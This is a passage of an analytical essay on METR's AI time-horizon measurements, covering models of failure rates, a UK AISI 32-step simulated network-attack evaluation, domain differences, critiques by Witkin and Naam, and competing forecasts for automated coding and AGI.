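The first three rows use the original tasks and the last uses the larger set. Opus 4.5 fits the prediction worst. Its 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. It was much better than GPT-5 on long tasks without being much more dependable on short ones. Mythos Preview comes closer to the prediction, though its 50% horizon is only a lower limit.

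All four models fall short of the prediction, as they would if tasks of the same length differed in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are familiar and half are awkward. Its failure rate is constant within each kind, with a 50% horizon of 20 hours on the familiar tasks and 30 minutes on the awkward ones. On the mixture, its success rate falls to 80% at about 21 minutes and to 50% at about 118 minutes. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 38 minutes from that 50% horizon, even though the agent fits the model exactly on each kind of task. Any such mixture puts the 80% horizon below 0.32 of the 50% horizon.

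METR has more direct evidence that tasks differ. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute carried the same risk of failure on every task, GPT-5 would succeed six times out of six on only a few percent of these tasks.

Work inside OpenAI follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, which predicts about 21% for the longer tasks. In March the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, for which the model predicts about 5%.

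Ord's formula is therefore a decent reminder that requiring high reliability drastically shortens the horizon, but it is a poor general explanation of failure. Many failures seem to happen because the task contains something the agent can't do, however often it tries, and longer tasks are more likely to contain such an obstacle. An agent that completes a long task has probably handled a wider range of difficulties as well as avoided more slips, so completing long tasks is somewhat better evidence of general ability than producing long lists of Tower of Hanoi moves.

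### Thirty-two counted steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counts how many steps a model completes in a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

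If every step were equally risky, a model that finishes all 32 steps in three out of ten attempts would get each step right about 96% of the time, and its failed attempts would end after 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts lasted about 18 steps on average, which suggests that some later steps were harder for it than the early ones, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

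These steps build on one another, unlike the repeated button presses in Richens and colleagues' proof. The exercise is good evidence that a model can carry out a long and varied plan, but it is no evidence of breadth, because every step belongs to one goal in one field. The simulated network also had no defenders reacting to the intruder, so a clumsy move had little consequence.

### Beyond tasks that a program can mark

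METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. To see whether other kinds of work show the same trend, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to existing tests, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially in these fields too, but from very different levels. Models had horizons of an hour or more on several tests of coding and reasoning, compared with about two minutes on the computer-operation tests. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a single number can't describe a model's general capability.

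The 2025 comparison used less reliable data than METR's main suite and often relied on estimates of how long people took. Its exact horizons are also out of date. Still, if an agent can do a day's programming but only two minutes of clicking through menus, its chain length depends on the kind of task the examiner chooses.

Within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the benchmark tells us "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He lists differences that METR itself acknowledged:

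- A program scores every answer, which leaves little room for open-ended work or judgement.
- No task involves other agents, whether as partners or rivals.
- Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource.
- Few tasks punish a mistake severely.

The caller with the telephone faces these conditions. The caller has to persuade people, has ten minutes of credit, and may lose the council's goodwill with one careless remark. A model could have a horizon of a month on METR's tasks and still be bad at the caller's task. Witkin also complains that METR timed too few people and drew them from too narrow a circle. That could shift the horizons considerably, but it threatens the trend less, since every model is measured against the same human times. "Almost nothing" therefore goes too far. METR's results are strong evidence that models have become much better at long, well-specified software tasks,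 though Witkin is right that such tasks are a small part of most people's work.

METR has tested some of the difference and found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that for the November 2026 update METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is easier to use in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer at once, whereas it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

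Even within one company, agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. According to OpenAI's records, its agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a horizon of about nine minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and on Epoch AI's index of general capability are 41 and 33 times as long. METR had already warned that an expert who knows a project well may work much faster than its contractors, who have little background on each task, but Naam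 says this explains at most a tenfold gap.

The comparison is a fair test of the assumption that benchmark hours are equivalent to hours of office work. It is a weaker test of METR's own measurements, since the estimates Naam criticises are extrapolations to newer models. Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may attempt harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

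The speed of improvement is harder to establish than the gap. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but converting this into a horizon requires a curve relating success rate to task length. The 50% horizon doubled every seven or eight months under Ord's formula, and in less than five months under METR's formula with a k of 1. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is useful evidence, but it covers only four months at one company.

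### Dating automated coding and AGI

To turn horizons into dates, a forecaster chooses a horizon at which AI could do some important job, then extends the trend to that point. Suppose AI could automate most programming once it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026, so the horizon would have to double between five and six more times.

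| Assumption | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks resemble real work | Spring 2028 | Around the start of 2030 |
| Real horizons are 33 times shorter | Late 2029 | Late 2032 |

With a working month as the threshold instead, the earliest date would be spring 2027. A forecaster can't determine the right threshold from the trend. Programmers also decide what is worth building, and that may not get easier for AI just because it can complete longer tasks.

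*METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 forum post, makes this kind of forecast. It calculates that horizons were growing tenfold a year, predicts that the pace will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of computing budgets, and gives a median of three years until AGI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, expects the trend to accelerate, as he said in the 2023 discussion of Ngo's post. He thinks an AI that is very good at tasks that take about half an hour will need little further training to handle much longer ones, and will also speed up AI research. His group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, therefore had horizons growing faster than exponentially.

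Its early record is mixed, and a single release above or below a forecast is a weak reason to move the forecast by years. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's page called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. The commenter was right about 2025, since Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes that November. But Mythos Preview reached about four hours early in 2026, a few months later than the curve predicted. Greenblatt had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was plausible if progress was very fast, and concluded from GPT-5's result that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

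The scenario's forecasts have since moved ahead of METR's measurements again. According to Naam, the scenario had models completing tasks that take months by late 2026, compared with METR's figure of a week, and it overestimates the length of real research tasks more than a hundredfold. The AI Futures Project later revised its forecasts. In November 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He means a period in which AI systems improve AI research, producing better systems that improve the research further.

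The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction.

The forecasts are more than twenty years apart partly because they are about different events. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short would delay the date. Kokotajlo's intelligence explosion requires AI that is good at AI research. But Kokotajlo also expects broad superhuman ability to follow quickly, so the two groups do disagree. The institute has noted that recent benchmark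 results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI that is better at software tasks speeds up AI research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that progress there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. That supports part of Kokotajlo's argument. Naam points to work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this yet because Anthropic redacted the most important data. Mother Jones reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra has called for far more and better evidence.
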